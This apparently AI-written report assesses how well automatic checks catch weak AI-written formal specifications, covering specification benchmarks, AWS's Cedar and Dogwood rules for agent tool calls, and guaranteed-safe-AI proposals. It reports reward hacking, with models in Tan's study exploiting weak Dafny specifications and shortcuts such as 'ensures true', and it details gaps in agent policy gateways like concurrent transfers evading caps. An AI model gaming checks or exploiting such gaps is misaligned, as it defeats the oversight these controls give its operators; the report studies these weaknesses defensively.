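| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

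The best score, 46 of 164 (28%), is close to the score for specifications written by people. Researchers with years of theorem-proving experience had written and cross-reviewed their own specifications for all 164 exercises, and only 50 of those (30%) passed the same proofs. Many of the failures must therefore come from Gemini's limits as a prover.

The zeros in the last column are more encouraging. None of the 107 specifications that passed the tests with right outputs was found to accept a wrong output. The tests themselves can't explain this, because they don't filter out weak specifications and even `True` would pass them.

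One reason for caution is that ten wrong outputs per exercise is a small sample. Gemini also first judged informally whether a specification accepted each wrong output, and attempted a proof only if it thought so. If it misjudged, as GPT-5.3-Codex did for a quarter of faulty specifications, the weakness would go undetected. The exercises are also easy, and the authors could read a correct program, which settles most questions about what the description means.

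Most of the visible errors were mistakes in using the specification language. The three strongest models wrote 156 specifications that failed to compile, and 45% of these confused types, such as natural numbers and integers. These errors delay a project, but they can't lead to a false proof.

### Postconditions in ordinary Python

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* asks language models to write preconditions and postconditions as Python functions, which avoids unfamiliar languages. Its 40 tasks are new variations on HumanEval exercises, so the models can't recall them. Each of 24 models made ten attempts at every task. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were already old by 2026.

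No language model got all the tasks right. Preconditions were easier than postconditions, perhaps because they were usually much simpler. When the best-known commercial models failed, their answers were often close to correct. These models were slightly more likely than open models to write postconditions that were too strong and rejected correct outputs.

The study also shows how much a score depends on the tests. It began with 603 handwritten tests for postconditions, which exercised every branch of the reference programs, but adding 1,662 automatically generated tests exposed wrong answers that the first set had accepted. Some of the new tests used wrong outputs produced by mutants of the reference programs.

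### Properties that are true by construction

A system specification serves a different purpose from a postcondition for an exercise. An engineer describes a design and states properties it should have, hoping that a model checker will find a case where one fails.

In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026), Hillel Wayne looks at what happens when beginners have AI write these properties. Wayne is an expert in TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent and distributed systems. He says 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude". His main example is one project with specifications in both Alloy and TLA+.

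The Alloy specification concerns importing a snapshot of data from another computer. It defines when an import is allowed:

*can import* = the policy allows unsigned imports, or the snapshot is signed

It then asks Alloy to check two assertions:

1. If the policy doesn't allow unsigned imports and the snapshot isn't signed, the import is not allowed.
2. If the snapshot is signed, the import is allowed.

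Both assertions follow directly from the definition. If neither half of an "or" is true, the whole is false, and if one half is true, the whole is true. The assertions could fail only if someone had written the definition incorrectly. They have names such as "UnsignedImportMustBeDenied", which could easily make a reader think Alloy has checked the system's security. The specification doesn't compile, so Wayne concludes that nobody ran it.

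The TLA+ specification has a similar problem. One step both records that the system has detected a dangerous payload and sets the decision to "block". The property to check is that the decision is "block" whenever the system has detected a payload. This mostly repeats what the step already does, though it isn't a tautology, since a mistake in the step could violate it.

A check for formulas that are always true would catch the two Alloy assertions once a tool substitutes the definition, but it would miss the TLA+ property. Mutation testing might even make that property look good, because a mutant that changes "block" to "allow" violates it.

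Wayne says he sees this problem in almost every AI-written formal specification. The properties would catch a forgotten condition or a variable someone didn't update, but not faults that arise from concurrency or from combining several steps that are harmless separately. He thinks finding those faults is the main value of formal methods. He and a client also failed to get Claude to write a good liveness property, even with explicit instructions.

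Wayne's evidence is a few examples and his general impression, not a count. He also gives a counterexample, in which an experienced specifier used AI to write a much more demanding property. It requires that a read never return a version of the data older than the latest committed one. Wayne warned that the article, written in March 2026, might be out of date by June.

### Why the results differ so much

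Claude Opus 4.6 appears in both the CLEVER audit and Verus-SpecBench, and its success rate ranges from 42% to 99% depending on the task and the measure:

| Measure for Claude Opus 4.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| CLEVER: valid in the agent's own judgment, best of up to three runs | 98.8% |
| CLEVER: valid in the agent's own judgment, first run | 91.3% |
| CLEVER: proved equivalent to a sound reference, first run | 72.5% |
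| Verus-SpecBench: passes every hidden test, one attempt | 51.1% |
| CLEVER: proved equivalent to any reference, best of up to three runs | 41.6% |

The lowest figure is a poor measure of Claude's ability because it mostly reflects CLEVER's faulty references. The highest figure probably overstates that ability because no independent test confirmed the agent's judgment. The contest problems are harder than the CLEVER exercises, and the cost limit and Verus's restrictions may also lower the score on them.

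Writing a specification from a HumanEval description is mainly translation, because the description already states what the program should do. Wayne's examples involve a different task, since somebody in the Alloy project had to decide which properties were worth checking. An agent can translate every sentence correctly and still choose properties that no plausible design would violate.

The users also differed. The agents in the audit had a working Lean setup, task instructions and, in later runs, advice on edge cases, while the developer of the Alloy project apparently never ran the tool. Wayne says he can usually get more interesting properties from a language model than most of his clients can, which suggests that some of the weakness comes from what people ask for.

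Newer language models will probably do better on the benchmarks. In the Rocq study, GPT-4o wrote seven specifications that passed and Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote 46, although much of the difference was in whether the Rocq compiled. It is harder to say whether newer models would also avoid the problem Wayne describes, because in all of these benchmarks the model is given what the program should do, and none measures how well it chooses what to require.

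## Automatic checks on AI-written rules for software agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, in which a language model drafts formal rules for AI agents and a solver checks the drafts. The service became available to all customers in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Most public information about how it works comes from AWS itself.

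An agent affects the outside world by calling tools, such as a program that pays refunds. In AgentCore these calls go through a gateway, which checks them against rules written in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access control. The gateway allows a call if at least one `permit` rule applies to it and no `forbid` rule does, and blocks every other call.

A set of Cedar rules is a specification of acceptable tool calls. The gateway refuses any call that breaks the rules, so nobody has to prove that the agent complies. But if the rules are too weak, the gateway lets harmful calls through.

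### From an English sentence to a formula

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the drafting process:

1. An administrator states in English which tools the agent may call, and when.
2. A language model translates this into Cedar.
3. The service builds a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools and checks that the draft refers only to tools and inputs that exist.
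4. A tool called Cedar Analysis turns each rule into a logical formula. It looks for rules that allow everything, rules that deny everything, and conditions that can never hold.
5. Any errors it finds guide corrections to the draft.

Step 4 applies the satisfiability and always-true checks described earlier to access rules. Cedar suits these checks because it has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, so a solver can cover every possible request.

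When the administrator attaches rules to a gateway, the service also analyses the set as a whole. By default, it refuses to create a rule if the analysis finds a problem, but AWS's *CreatePolicy* documents a setting to ignore the findings.

### What the analysis finds in AWS's examples

One of AWS's examples is a rule meant to permit refunds of up to $1,000 if the customer's tier is "Gold" or "Platinum", but its author wrote "and" instead of "or". A customer has only one tier, so the solver finds no request that satisfies the condition.

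Another rule permits a bulk discount if the order quantity is at least 100, or below 100, or the customer is Platinum. Here the solver looks for a request that the rule does *not* permit and finds none. Every quantity satisfies one of the first two conditions, so the Platinum condition has no effect.

Some faults appear only when rules are combined. In AWS's third example, a `permit` rule allows Gold customers refunds under $100, and a `forbid` rule blocks refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The `permit` rule has an effect only if some request satisfies this condition:

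(Gold and amount < 100) and not ((Gold or Platinum) and amount < 500)

Any amount below 100 is also below 500, so no request does. The `forbid` rule cancels the `permit` rule completely.

Of these three faults, the one in the discount rule makes the rules too weak, and the other two make them too strong. An impossible condition is more dangerous in a `forbid` rule, because the rule then blocks nothing and no customer has a reason to complain. The service seems to check for this too, since PolicyLayer's *policy_generation_list_assets*, a third-party listing of one of its functions, includes DENY_NONE among the possible findings, along with ALLOW_ALL, ALLOW_NONE and DENY_ALL.

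### Comparing two sets of rules

Cedar Analysis can also compare an edited set of rules with the old one. It checks whether the new set allows any request that the old set denied, and whether the new set denies any request that the old set allowed. If the new set does neither, the two sets are equivalent. If it allows more requests and denies none that the old set allowed, it is more permissive, or weaker in the terms of this report.

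In AWS's example, the old rule permits a discount on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition so that the exception applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This widens the permission because it narrows the exception, although an added condition may look like a restriction. An order for 73 limited-edition items was blocked before and is now allowed. No order that was allowed before is now blocked, so the analysis labels the discount rules "more permissive". It labels the refund rules, which the editor did not change, "equivalent".

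This comparison can detect a weakened rule that passes every other test, but it needs an earlier version that somebody trusts.

### A refund limit with an extra zero

Suppose a company wants its agent to pay only refunds below $500, and the language model adds a zero. With the names shortened, the draft is:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 5000 };
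```

The table shows how this rule does in AWS's tests:

| Test | Result for the wrong limit |
|---|---|
| Do the tool and its input exist? | Yes |
| Can the condition hold? | Yes, for a refund of $100 |
| Does the rule allow everything? | No, it denies a refund of $6,000 |
| Does a `forbid` rule cancel it? | No, there is no `forbid` rule |

The correct rule would get the same results, so these tests can't distinguish a limit of 500 from a limit of 5,000. Only the administrator's English sentence contains the right number, and the solver's input doesn't include that sentence.

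If the company already had a rule with the correct limit, the comparison would show that the new draft is more permissive. That would help if nobody had meant to change the limit. But if the administrator had asked to raise it from $500 to $600, she would expect that result and might approve the draft.

The number can also be right and the unit wrong. If the refund tool counts in cents, a limit of 500 means five dollars.

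### How often the drafts are wrong

AWS says feedback from the analysis significantly improves the accuracy of its drafts, but it gives no figures. Researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology have measured how well language models write Cedar outside AWS's service.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave language models 375 English requirements, each with a schema. A solver checked each draft against upper limits on what it may allow and lower limits on what it must allow. A draft counted as correct only if it passed every check.

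| Language model | Valid Cedar | Fully correct | Upper-limit checks failed | Must-allow checks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% | 35.7% | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% | 39.6% | 12.4% |

Almost every draft was valid, but only about a third were right, and the drafts were more often too weak than too strong. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a rule about payments by finance managers. Every payment has to happen within business hours, and the invoice also needs approval, except when the manager is on the company network. A natural draft has one `permit` rule for approved invoices during business hours and another for managers on the network. The second rule leaves out business hours, so a manager on the network can issue a payment at midnight.

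This draft would probably pass AWS's general tests, because each rule allows some requests and denies others, and there is no `forbid` rule to conflict with them. Checking the draft against an upper limit on payments outside business hours catches the mistake, and the solver can return the midnight payment as a counterexample.

Such counterexamples also help a language model repair its work. Zhou and colleagues gave a small model they had trained on Cedar a list of the checks its drafts had failed, with counterexamples where available. One round of repair with this feedback raised the model's success rate from 43% to 64%, compared with 45% when they told it only that a draft was wrong. This supports AWS's claim that a solver's feedback is useful, although AWS's general tests produce much less feedback on a draft like the midnight one.

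Somebody still has to set the limits correctly. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) breaks the English requirements into small conditions, has a reviewer approve each one, and calculates the limits from the approved conditions. In a test on 200 requirements, a language model wrote rules equivalent to the reference in 132 cases when working directly from the English, and in 178 when given the reviewed limits.

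Of the other 22 cases, three did not finish. In the remaining 19, the rules passed every check but the limits were wrong. In 16 of those, the only error was that the limits required the rules to allow something the reference forbids. The study has not yet tested the system with human reviewers, who might catch more of these mistakes or different ones.

This also affects the *RAISE* results. The limits in *RAISE* come from the same system, so some of the drafts it marked wrong may have been right. But only about a tenth of the limits in the *AutoCedar* test were wrong, and a similar error rate in *RAISE* would not explain why two-thirds of the drafts failed.

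Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, built a system much like AWS's. One language model drafts Cedar rules, Cedar's tools look for vacuous and conflicting ones, and another language model judges whether the rules have the right meaning. Mondl and colleagues gave the system a safety policy for agents that handle medical records, then replayed recorded agent runs against the resulting rules. An earlier team had hand-coded guardrails for 23 of the policy's 88 rules. In one set of runs with those guardrails in place, the agent tried to change a record in 86 runs, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of those runs.

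Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy, which may be true. But a rule set that blocked every change would have scored 86 out of 86. They measured coverage but not whether the agents could still do their work, so the result doesn't show whether the rules are suitably strict or too strict.

None of these studies tested AgentCore itself, and neither AWS nor the researchers report what share of faulty drafts its checks catch.

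### Rules about what the agent did earlier

Cedar considers each request separately, so it can't express Rule B, which forbids payment after a big request until a review has happened. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can depend on the agent's earlier actions. Every Cedar rule is a valid Dogwood rule. AgentCore supports both languages.

Dogwood puts these conditions in a clause marked `temporal`. A version of Rule B, with the names shortened and the gateway left out, might be:

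```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 200 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"Review"::response{ output.approved: true }
};
```

This rule blocks refunds over $200 unless a review in the past hour ended in approval. It is too weak because the review doesn't have to be of the same refund, so one approval would allow every large refund for an hour. A similar rule in AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* avoids this by requiring the approval and the refund to have the same charge number.

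Even AWS's version lets the agent refund the same charge twice while the approval is still recent. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a single-use approval pattern that permits a payment only if none has completed since the last approval. But if the agent sent two payments at once, both could presumably pass, because neither would have completed when the gateway checked the other.

Dogwood can also add up amounts, so a company could limit the total an agent refunds on one claim. That would help stop the customer who splits a big claim into ten small ones. But its history covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count.

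Rule A, which requires a review to happen eventually, is a liveness property and is not yet supported. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, AWS plans to add liveness properties.

### What AWS still checks

InfoQ also reports that Cedar's automated analysis does not support temporal conditions, and that a rule set containing them can no longer be formally analysed. AWS gave this as its reason for creating a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

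AWS's account of how it drafts Dogwood rules is consistent with that report. A language model splits a document into single rules, the service sets aside any that Dogwood can't express, and the language model translates the rest. Dogwood's tools then check that each rule is well formed and that every name in it exists in the schema. These checks don't confirm that a rule means what the author intended, so AWS tells users to compare each rule with the original sentence.

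The reference documentation is less clear. Its example command for creating a temporal rule uses the setting that rejects a rule if the Cedar analyzer finds a problem, so the analyzer may still run on temporal rules. According to InfoQ, the interpreter evaluates the temporal condition first and passes the result to Cedar as an extra input. An analyzer could treat that input as unknown and still find a contradiction in the rest of the rule, such as a tier that must be both Gold and Platinum. AWS doesn't say whether its analyzer does this. In late November 2026, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* still described automated reasoning for Cedar drafts and did not mention any for temporal conditions.

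AWS's documentation warns users about several mistakes that a check of syntax and names would miss:

- **A condition that can never hold.** One rule permits a transfer only after the agent has looked up the account. If no rule permits the lookup, it never succeeds, so the gateway never allows a transfer.
- **A rule that blocks itself.** A rule is meant to forbid a second transfer within a minute of the last one. If it counts requests instead of completed transfers, the current request matches its own condition, and the gateway refuses every transfer.

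InfoQ describes another example from AWS's announcement, in which a $5,000 cap counts only completed transfers. An agent can send three $2,000 transfers at once, and all three pass because none has completed yet. Counting requested transfers would block the third.

The first two mistakes are vacuity or contradiction in a new setting, and tools have found such faults in temporal formulas since the 1990s. But the classic methods work on a fixed list of facts that are true or false, while Dogwood rules also compare account numbers and add up amounts. The rules use part of first-order temporal logic, and no algorithm can decide satisfiability for the full logic. Useful checks on a restricted language are still possible. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) uses first-order temporal logic to define several analyses of changing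 access rules, and an algorithm can always complete these analyses.

A much simpler search would catch the missing lookup permission. A tool could start with an empty history, add only actions that the rules permit, and see whether it ever reaches an allowed transfer. It could ignore account numbers and amounts at first. If it found no allowed transfer even then, the `permit` rule could never apply. The search would miss the flaw in the refund rule that doesn't check which refund the reviewer approved, because that rule allows some large refunds and blocks others.

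## Whether these checks would catch weak safety specifications written by AI at scale

AgentCore's rules limit which tools an agent may call. A more ambitious proposal would use formal specifications to limit what a powerful AI system may do to the world at large. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want such systems to carry a mathematical guarantee of safety, which they build from three parts:

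- **A world model** describes how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which of those effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the AI system satisfies the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

This resembles model checking, except that the model may have to describe patients or a power grid instead of a chip. "Safety" has its everyday meaning here, not Alpern and Schneider's technical one. One example specification in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) limits the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

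The guarantee depends on the world model being right. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that is about 37%. The formula does not account for anything the specification leaves out.

### Who would write the specifications

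Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety they would provide. At level 3, people write specifications by hand for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize. At level 5, AI writes the parts of a larger specification and people audit every part. At level 7, the specification would contain everything people might want in every situation. Language models could also write the world models, as programs that simulate the system. This could scale well because AI would do most of the work, but the programs might not predict the world accurately.

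Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the specifications would be hard to write. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about the world, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. An engineer could substitute something easier to measure, but a measure that tracks harm in normal conditions may stop tracking it once a capable AI system optimizes for it (Goodhart's law). Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will also help here, by criticizing proposed specifications and finding cases where two candidates give different results.

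The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this line of research with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In the original plan, AI assistants would draft world models and specifications under expert supervision, and human teams would audit the world models. A "gatekeeper" would then let an AI agent act only within the agreed specification. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, acknowledged that the specifications might not take account of everyone they affected.

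The programme has since changed course. Ammann's new plan, published in May 2026 under the old title *Safeguarded AI*, reports that AI has advanced faster than ARIA expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialized AI models to building verification tools. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, where eight new projects share £22 million, and is due to end in late 2027.

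The new plan makes specifications even more important. If AI agents search for the proofs and a small trusted program checks them, people no longer need to trust the agents, but they still need to trust the specifications and assumptions. As Ammann puts it, "the trust base concentrates into the specs". ARIA therefore wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and that help the people affected work out what they want. These are research goals, so we can't infer from them how many weak specifications such tools would catch.

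### Five kinds of weakness

The refund agent can illustrate five ways a safety specification could fail to protect anyone:

- **Always true or contradictory.** The rule is G(paid or not paid), or the assumptions about customers contradict each other.
- **Trigger never occurs.** The rule covers big requests, but nobody can make one in the model.
- **Missing requirement.** The model includes payments, but Rule A doesn't limit when they happen.
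- **Missing variable.** The agent also emails customers, and one email contains another customer's address. The model has requests, reviews and payments, but no emails.
- **Misleading stand-in.** "Reviewed" becomes true when a reviewer clicks a button. The company meant that a person should judge whether the claim is genuine, but a reviewer with 500 claims to clear might click without reading.

The table shows which checks could expose each weakness.

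| Weakness | Formula checks | Vacuity | Mutation | Coverage | Concrete cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true or contradictory | yes | sometimes | yes | yes | yes |
| Trigger never occurs | no | yes | sometimes | sometimes | only if the rule is at fault |
| Missing requirement | no | rarely | if a mutant lacks it | often | if someone writes the case |
| Missing variable | no | no | no | no | only with details the model lacks |
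| Misleading stand-in | no | no | no | no | only with details the model lacks |

"Formula checks" here means testing whether the formulas are satisfiable and whether they are always true. A solver can do this without a system to check the formulas against or a person to help. A missing trigger is nearly as easy to find.

Identifying a missing requirement takes more judgment. A tool can show that Rule A accepts payment before review, or that a refund limit allows a $4,999 refund, but someone at the company has to decide whether that is a mistake.

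The first four checks cannot detect a variable that is missing from the model. Mutating the model can change when the agent pays, but not what it emails, because no state contains an email. For the same reason, coverage could reach 100% despite the omission. Real systems have already had a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

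A misleading stand-in can even make a rule look good. Rule B fails if the engineer swaps the review and the payment, and it fails again if she makes "reviewed" false where it should be true. Both failures count in the rule's favour under mutation testing and coverage, because they show that it depends heavily on the word "reviewed". Neither check can show that clicking a button is a poor substitute for reading a claim.

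These results follow from what each check compares the specification with. Satisfiability checks compare it with itself, vacuity checks with a system, mutation testing and coverage with changed versions of a system, and testing on concrete cases with examples. None of them compares it directly with intent, which exists mostly in people's heads.

Labelled examples come closest to catching weak specifications, because a person chooses each label. But the label reflects only what that person knew about the case. "Idle, big request, reviewed, paid" looks fine to anyone at the company, but the label would change if the description added that the reviewer approved 500 claims that hour without opening any. Somebody has to think of adding that detail, and the model's vocabulary can't express it.

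Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, reach a similar conclusion about software that AI agents write. Verification can close the gap between a program and its specification, but not the gap between the specification and what people need, or the gap between the assumed environment and the real one. They leave those two gaps to human approval and to evidence from the running system.

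In their experiment, a specification for a document service said that users can read only the documents they own. AI verifiers that read the specifications before seeing any code raised at least one open question in 91% of runs, but none asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents.

### Can the world model make up for a weak specification?

Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model should include all future effects "relevant to the safety specification". Read literally, this condition allows the model to leave out any variable that doesn't bear on the specification. If no rule mentions privacy, the agent's emails are irrelevant, and a model without them meets the condition. The condition does help when the specification contains a broad idea such as harm, because the engineer then has to model every way harm could occur. But a broad idea is also the hardest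 to formalize, so she is most likely to use a stand-in for it.

ARIA also plans to monitor the running system for observations that don't fit the model. This could expose a missing variable if that variable affects something the model does contain. If customers split their big claims, for example, the number of requests might rise far above what the model predicts. An email with the wrong address in it wouldn't affect anything in the refund model, so the monitor wouldn't detect the error.

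### What two imperfect checks would miss

Suppose AI writes 10,000 specifications, 1,000 of them are weak, and two automatic checks each catch 60% of the weak ones. Each check then misses 400.

If the checks fail independently, the second catches 60% of the 400 weak specifications that the first missed, leaving 160 undetected. If both checks miss the same specifications, all 400 remain undetected. Each check also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,000 good specifications, causing 450 unnecessary reviews.

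| Checks | Missed if failures are independent | Missed if failures coincide | Unnecessary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 450 |
| 2 | 160 | 400 | 900 |
| 3 | 64 | 400 | 1,350 |

Every new check adds work, but it helps only if it catches something the others miss. Two checks with different strengths could in principle catch more than two independent checks would, even all 1,000 between them. This is a reason to combine, say, a vacuity check with concrete examples instead of running two similar mutation tools.

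Checks could also miss the same specifications even if they had nothing in common. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 weak specifications have a missing variable or a misleading stand-in, and each check catches all the others. Each check then catches 60% of the weak specifications, but they all miss the same 400, so adding more checks of the same kind would not help.

As the specifications improve, a larger share of the alarms are false. In the example, a single check raises 1,050 alarms, and 57% of them are real. If better AI reduced the number of weak specifications from 1,000 to 100, the same check would raise 60 real alarms and 495 false ones. About one in nine would be real, and reviewers might start dismissing them, as some engineers did with vacuity alarms.

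A rate of 5% per specification may also be too low. In Sion and April's experiment, only 0.7% of the tests in the most thorough setup required something the reference program did not do. But a single failed test was enough to block a release. Even after Sion and April corrected an error in their test software, the tests would have blocked correct programs in 8 of 15 runs. If 100 tests each had an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, about half of all correct programs would fail at least one.

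### Why the errors might coincide

Suppose a company's policy is that a person must review every big refund before payment, and a language model takes "review" to mean that a review record exists. It writes a rule that checks for the record, examples with and without the record, and mutants that delete it. The rule classifies every example as the model expects and kills every mutant. All of this agreement comes from the same reading of the policy, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. GPT-5 made a similar mistake when it misread "colleagues" the same way three times.

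*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that when two checkers share their blind spots, the rate at which both miss an error approaches the rate for either one alone. Using different AI models should help only partly, because they share blind spots too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same developer or are individually more accurate. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them.

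Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit of majority voting is lost when programs tend to fail together. They had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems, then combined several solutions to each problem by majority vote. Voting among three programs gave only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

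In the invented example, independence would reduce missed specifications by 240, from 400 to 160. Achieving 43% of that reduction would leave about 300 missed specifications. This is a rough estimate, because the 43% comes from voting on programs and is unlikely to carry over exactly to checks on specifications.

Sion and April's experiment suggests that separating the checker from the author can matter more than changing the AI model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small web services and its own tests. The tests caught 85% of 46 faults that the experimenters or other AI models had planted in reference versions of the services. A second instance of Claude, which read the specification before the code and had not seen the first instance's conversation, caught 95%. GPT-5.5 in the same role caught 85%, the same as the author's own tests. Because the experiment compared only one pair of models,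 the gap between the two checkers could reflect a difference in ability rather than in blind spots. The checkers also had a precise specification, and safety specifications written by AI at scale may not be precise.

### What happens when only the drafts that pass survive

A company would probably have the language model rewrite each flagged draft until it passed the checks. This should reduce the number of weak specifications, but the checks can't detect the ones that remain, so running them again would show a perfect score.

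Training an AI model on the checks adds to this pressure, because the model learns to write whatever passes. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) saw this happen when rewarding language models for writing Dafny programs that passed the verifier. Their score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. A later round of training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1% on a benchmark that excluded the weak tasks Tan had identified.

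In Tan's experiment, the specifications stayed fixed while the programs changed to fit them. An AI model learning to write specifications can also change the specifications to fit the checks. If it were rewarded only for passing the verifier, it could succeed by writing `ensures true`. Huang and colleagues therefore also reward a contract for rejecting wrong outputs. In their example of finding the largest element of an array, a contract that only requires the result to be no smaller than any element rejects one of four wrong outputs. A contract that also requires the result to be in the array rejects three, so it earns a higher reward.

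This kind of reward is useful, but it needs protection against shortcuts. *AuXSpec* (2026), another system for training language models to write specifications, gives no reward to drafts that exclude a test's input from the valid inputs. Such a draft would otherwise pass because the test would no longer apply to it. The system also has rules against copying the test cases and using commands that skip a proof. Each rule blocks a shortcut that somebody anticipated or noticed. An AI model can take these shortcuts without intending to deceive anyone, since it only has to repeat whatever earned a reward.

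One precaution is to hide some checks from the author. Sion and April hide the tests from the AI builder, show it only the counterexamples its program fails on, and limit the exchange to three rounds. With many more rounds, the counterexamples might reveal most of what the tests check.

A company could also estimate what its checks miss by having people examine a random sample of the specifications that passed, provided the reviewers don't rely on the same checks. In the invented example, once people had repaired every weak specification that the two checks caught, a random 300 of the 10,000 would contain about five weak ones if the checks had failed independently, and about twelve if their failures had coincided.

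### The case for optimism

One reason for optimism is that a solver can run many of these checks on thousands of formulas overnight. Many real mistakes are also mechanical, like the misuses of Lean in the CLEVER audit. If AI catches such errors before anyone sees the draft, people can spend their time on missing requirements and on properties that stand in for the intended ones.

They can also ask for several independent drafts of each specification and compare them, but a simple vote among the drafts is risky. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program had to return the last position where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 drafts by one language model, five were correct, but eight made the same mistake of always allowing −1, so a vote would have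 chosen the mistake.

Dai and colleagues tried to make the drafts less alike. Their system cuts a language model's first drafts into fragments and uses them to build two small formal languages with different structures. The model then writes the specification separately in each language, and the system accepts the specification only if a solver proves two of the results equivalent. On easy programming tasks, two wrong drafts matched 25% of the time when both used the ordinary language and 22% when they used the two new ones. On harder tasks, the rate fell from 10% to 6%.

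The specifications the system accepted were much better than those chosen by voting, but they were far from reliable. Between 50% and 81% passed the evaluation, depending on the language model and the tasks, and the evaluation allowed some tests to remain undecided. The system accepted a specification for only 30% of the easy tasks and 9% of the hard ones, while voting accepted one for 73% and 49%. Declining to answer was often the right decision, because the models' first drafts included a correct specification for only 39% of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones. These were small, fast models, so stronger ones should improve both the pass rate and the acceptance rate, but a company that used this method for 10,000 specifications would still need a plan for the cases where the system declined to give one.

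Disagreement between drafts can reveal gaps in a task description. One task was to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but its description didn't cover the case where the word to look for is empty. In one of the new languages, eight of ten drafts gave "no" for this case, and in the other all ten gave "yes". Someone could ask the user in one sentence which answer they want.

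The third part of the optimistic case is that people are better at judging examples than formulas, as the TiCoder study suggested. Lahiri also proposes ways to reduce reviewing. One well-chosen rule about a whole module can replace hundreds of rules about single functions. Tools could also rank specifications by how many bugs they would prevent, so people see the most important ones first.

Sceptics can reply that all three methods start from the same task description. If the company's policy never mentions emails, independent drafts will probably all leave them out, so no disagreement will prompt a question. People who review examples see only the cases that a person or AI model generated. The TiCoder study also used small benchmark problems, where the right answer for an example is usually obvious, but it is much harder to tell whether a plan for running a power grid is acceptable.

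Defenders of guaranteed safe AI also propose making specifications deliberately strict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A specification that only listed known pathogens would be weak, since a new virus might not be on the list. A stricter one could forbid any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter human cells. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but the researchers who needed them would complain, so the problem would be noticed, whereas a pathogen missing from the list could go unnoticed. However, this approach works only for harms that somebody has thought of and can describe, and users will push to have the rule relaxed.

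Critics and defenders disagree most sharply about how much of the problem this approach can address. Critics object that supporters cite narrow, well-understood systems to argue that it is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is necessary. They ask how anyone would write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology. Some defenders concede that the approach suits chatbots poorly because natural language is too open-ended, but argue that secure software, power grids and supply chains would still be worth protecting, and that many narrow guarantees could add up. ARIA's move to cybersecurity fits that view, since a program's intended behaviour is usually easier to specify than what makes a conversation harmless.
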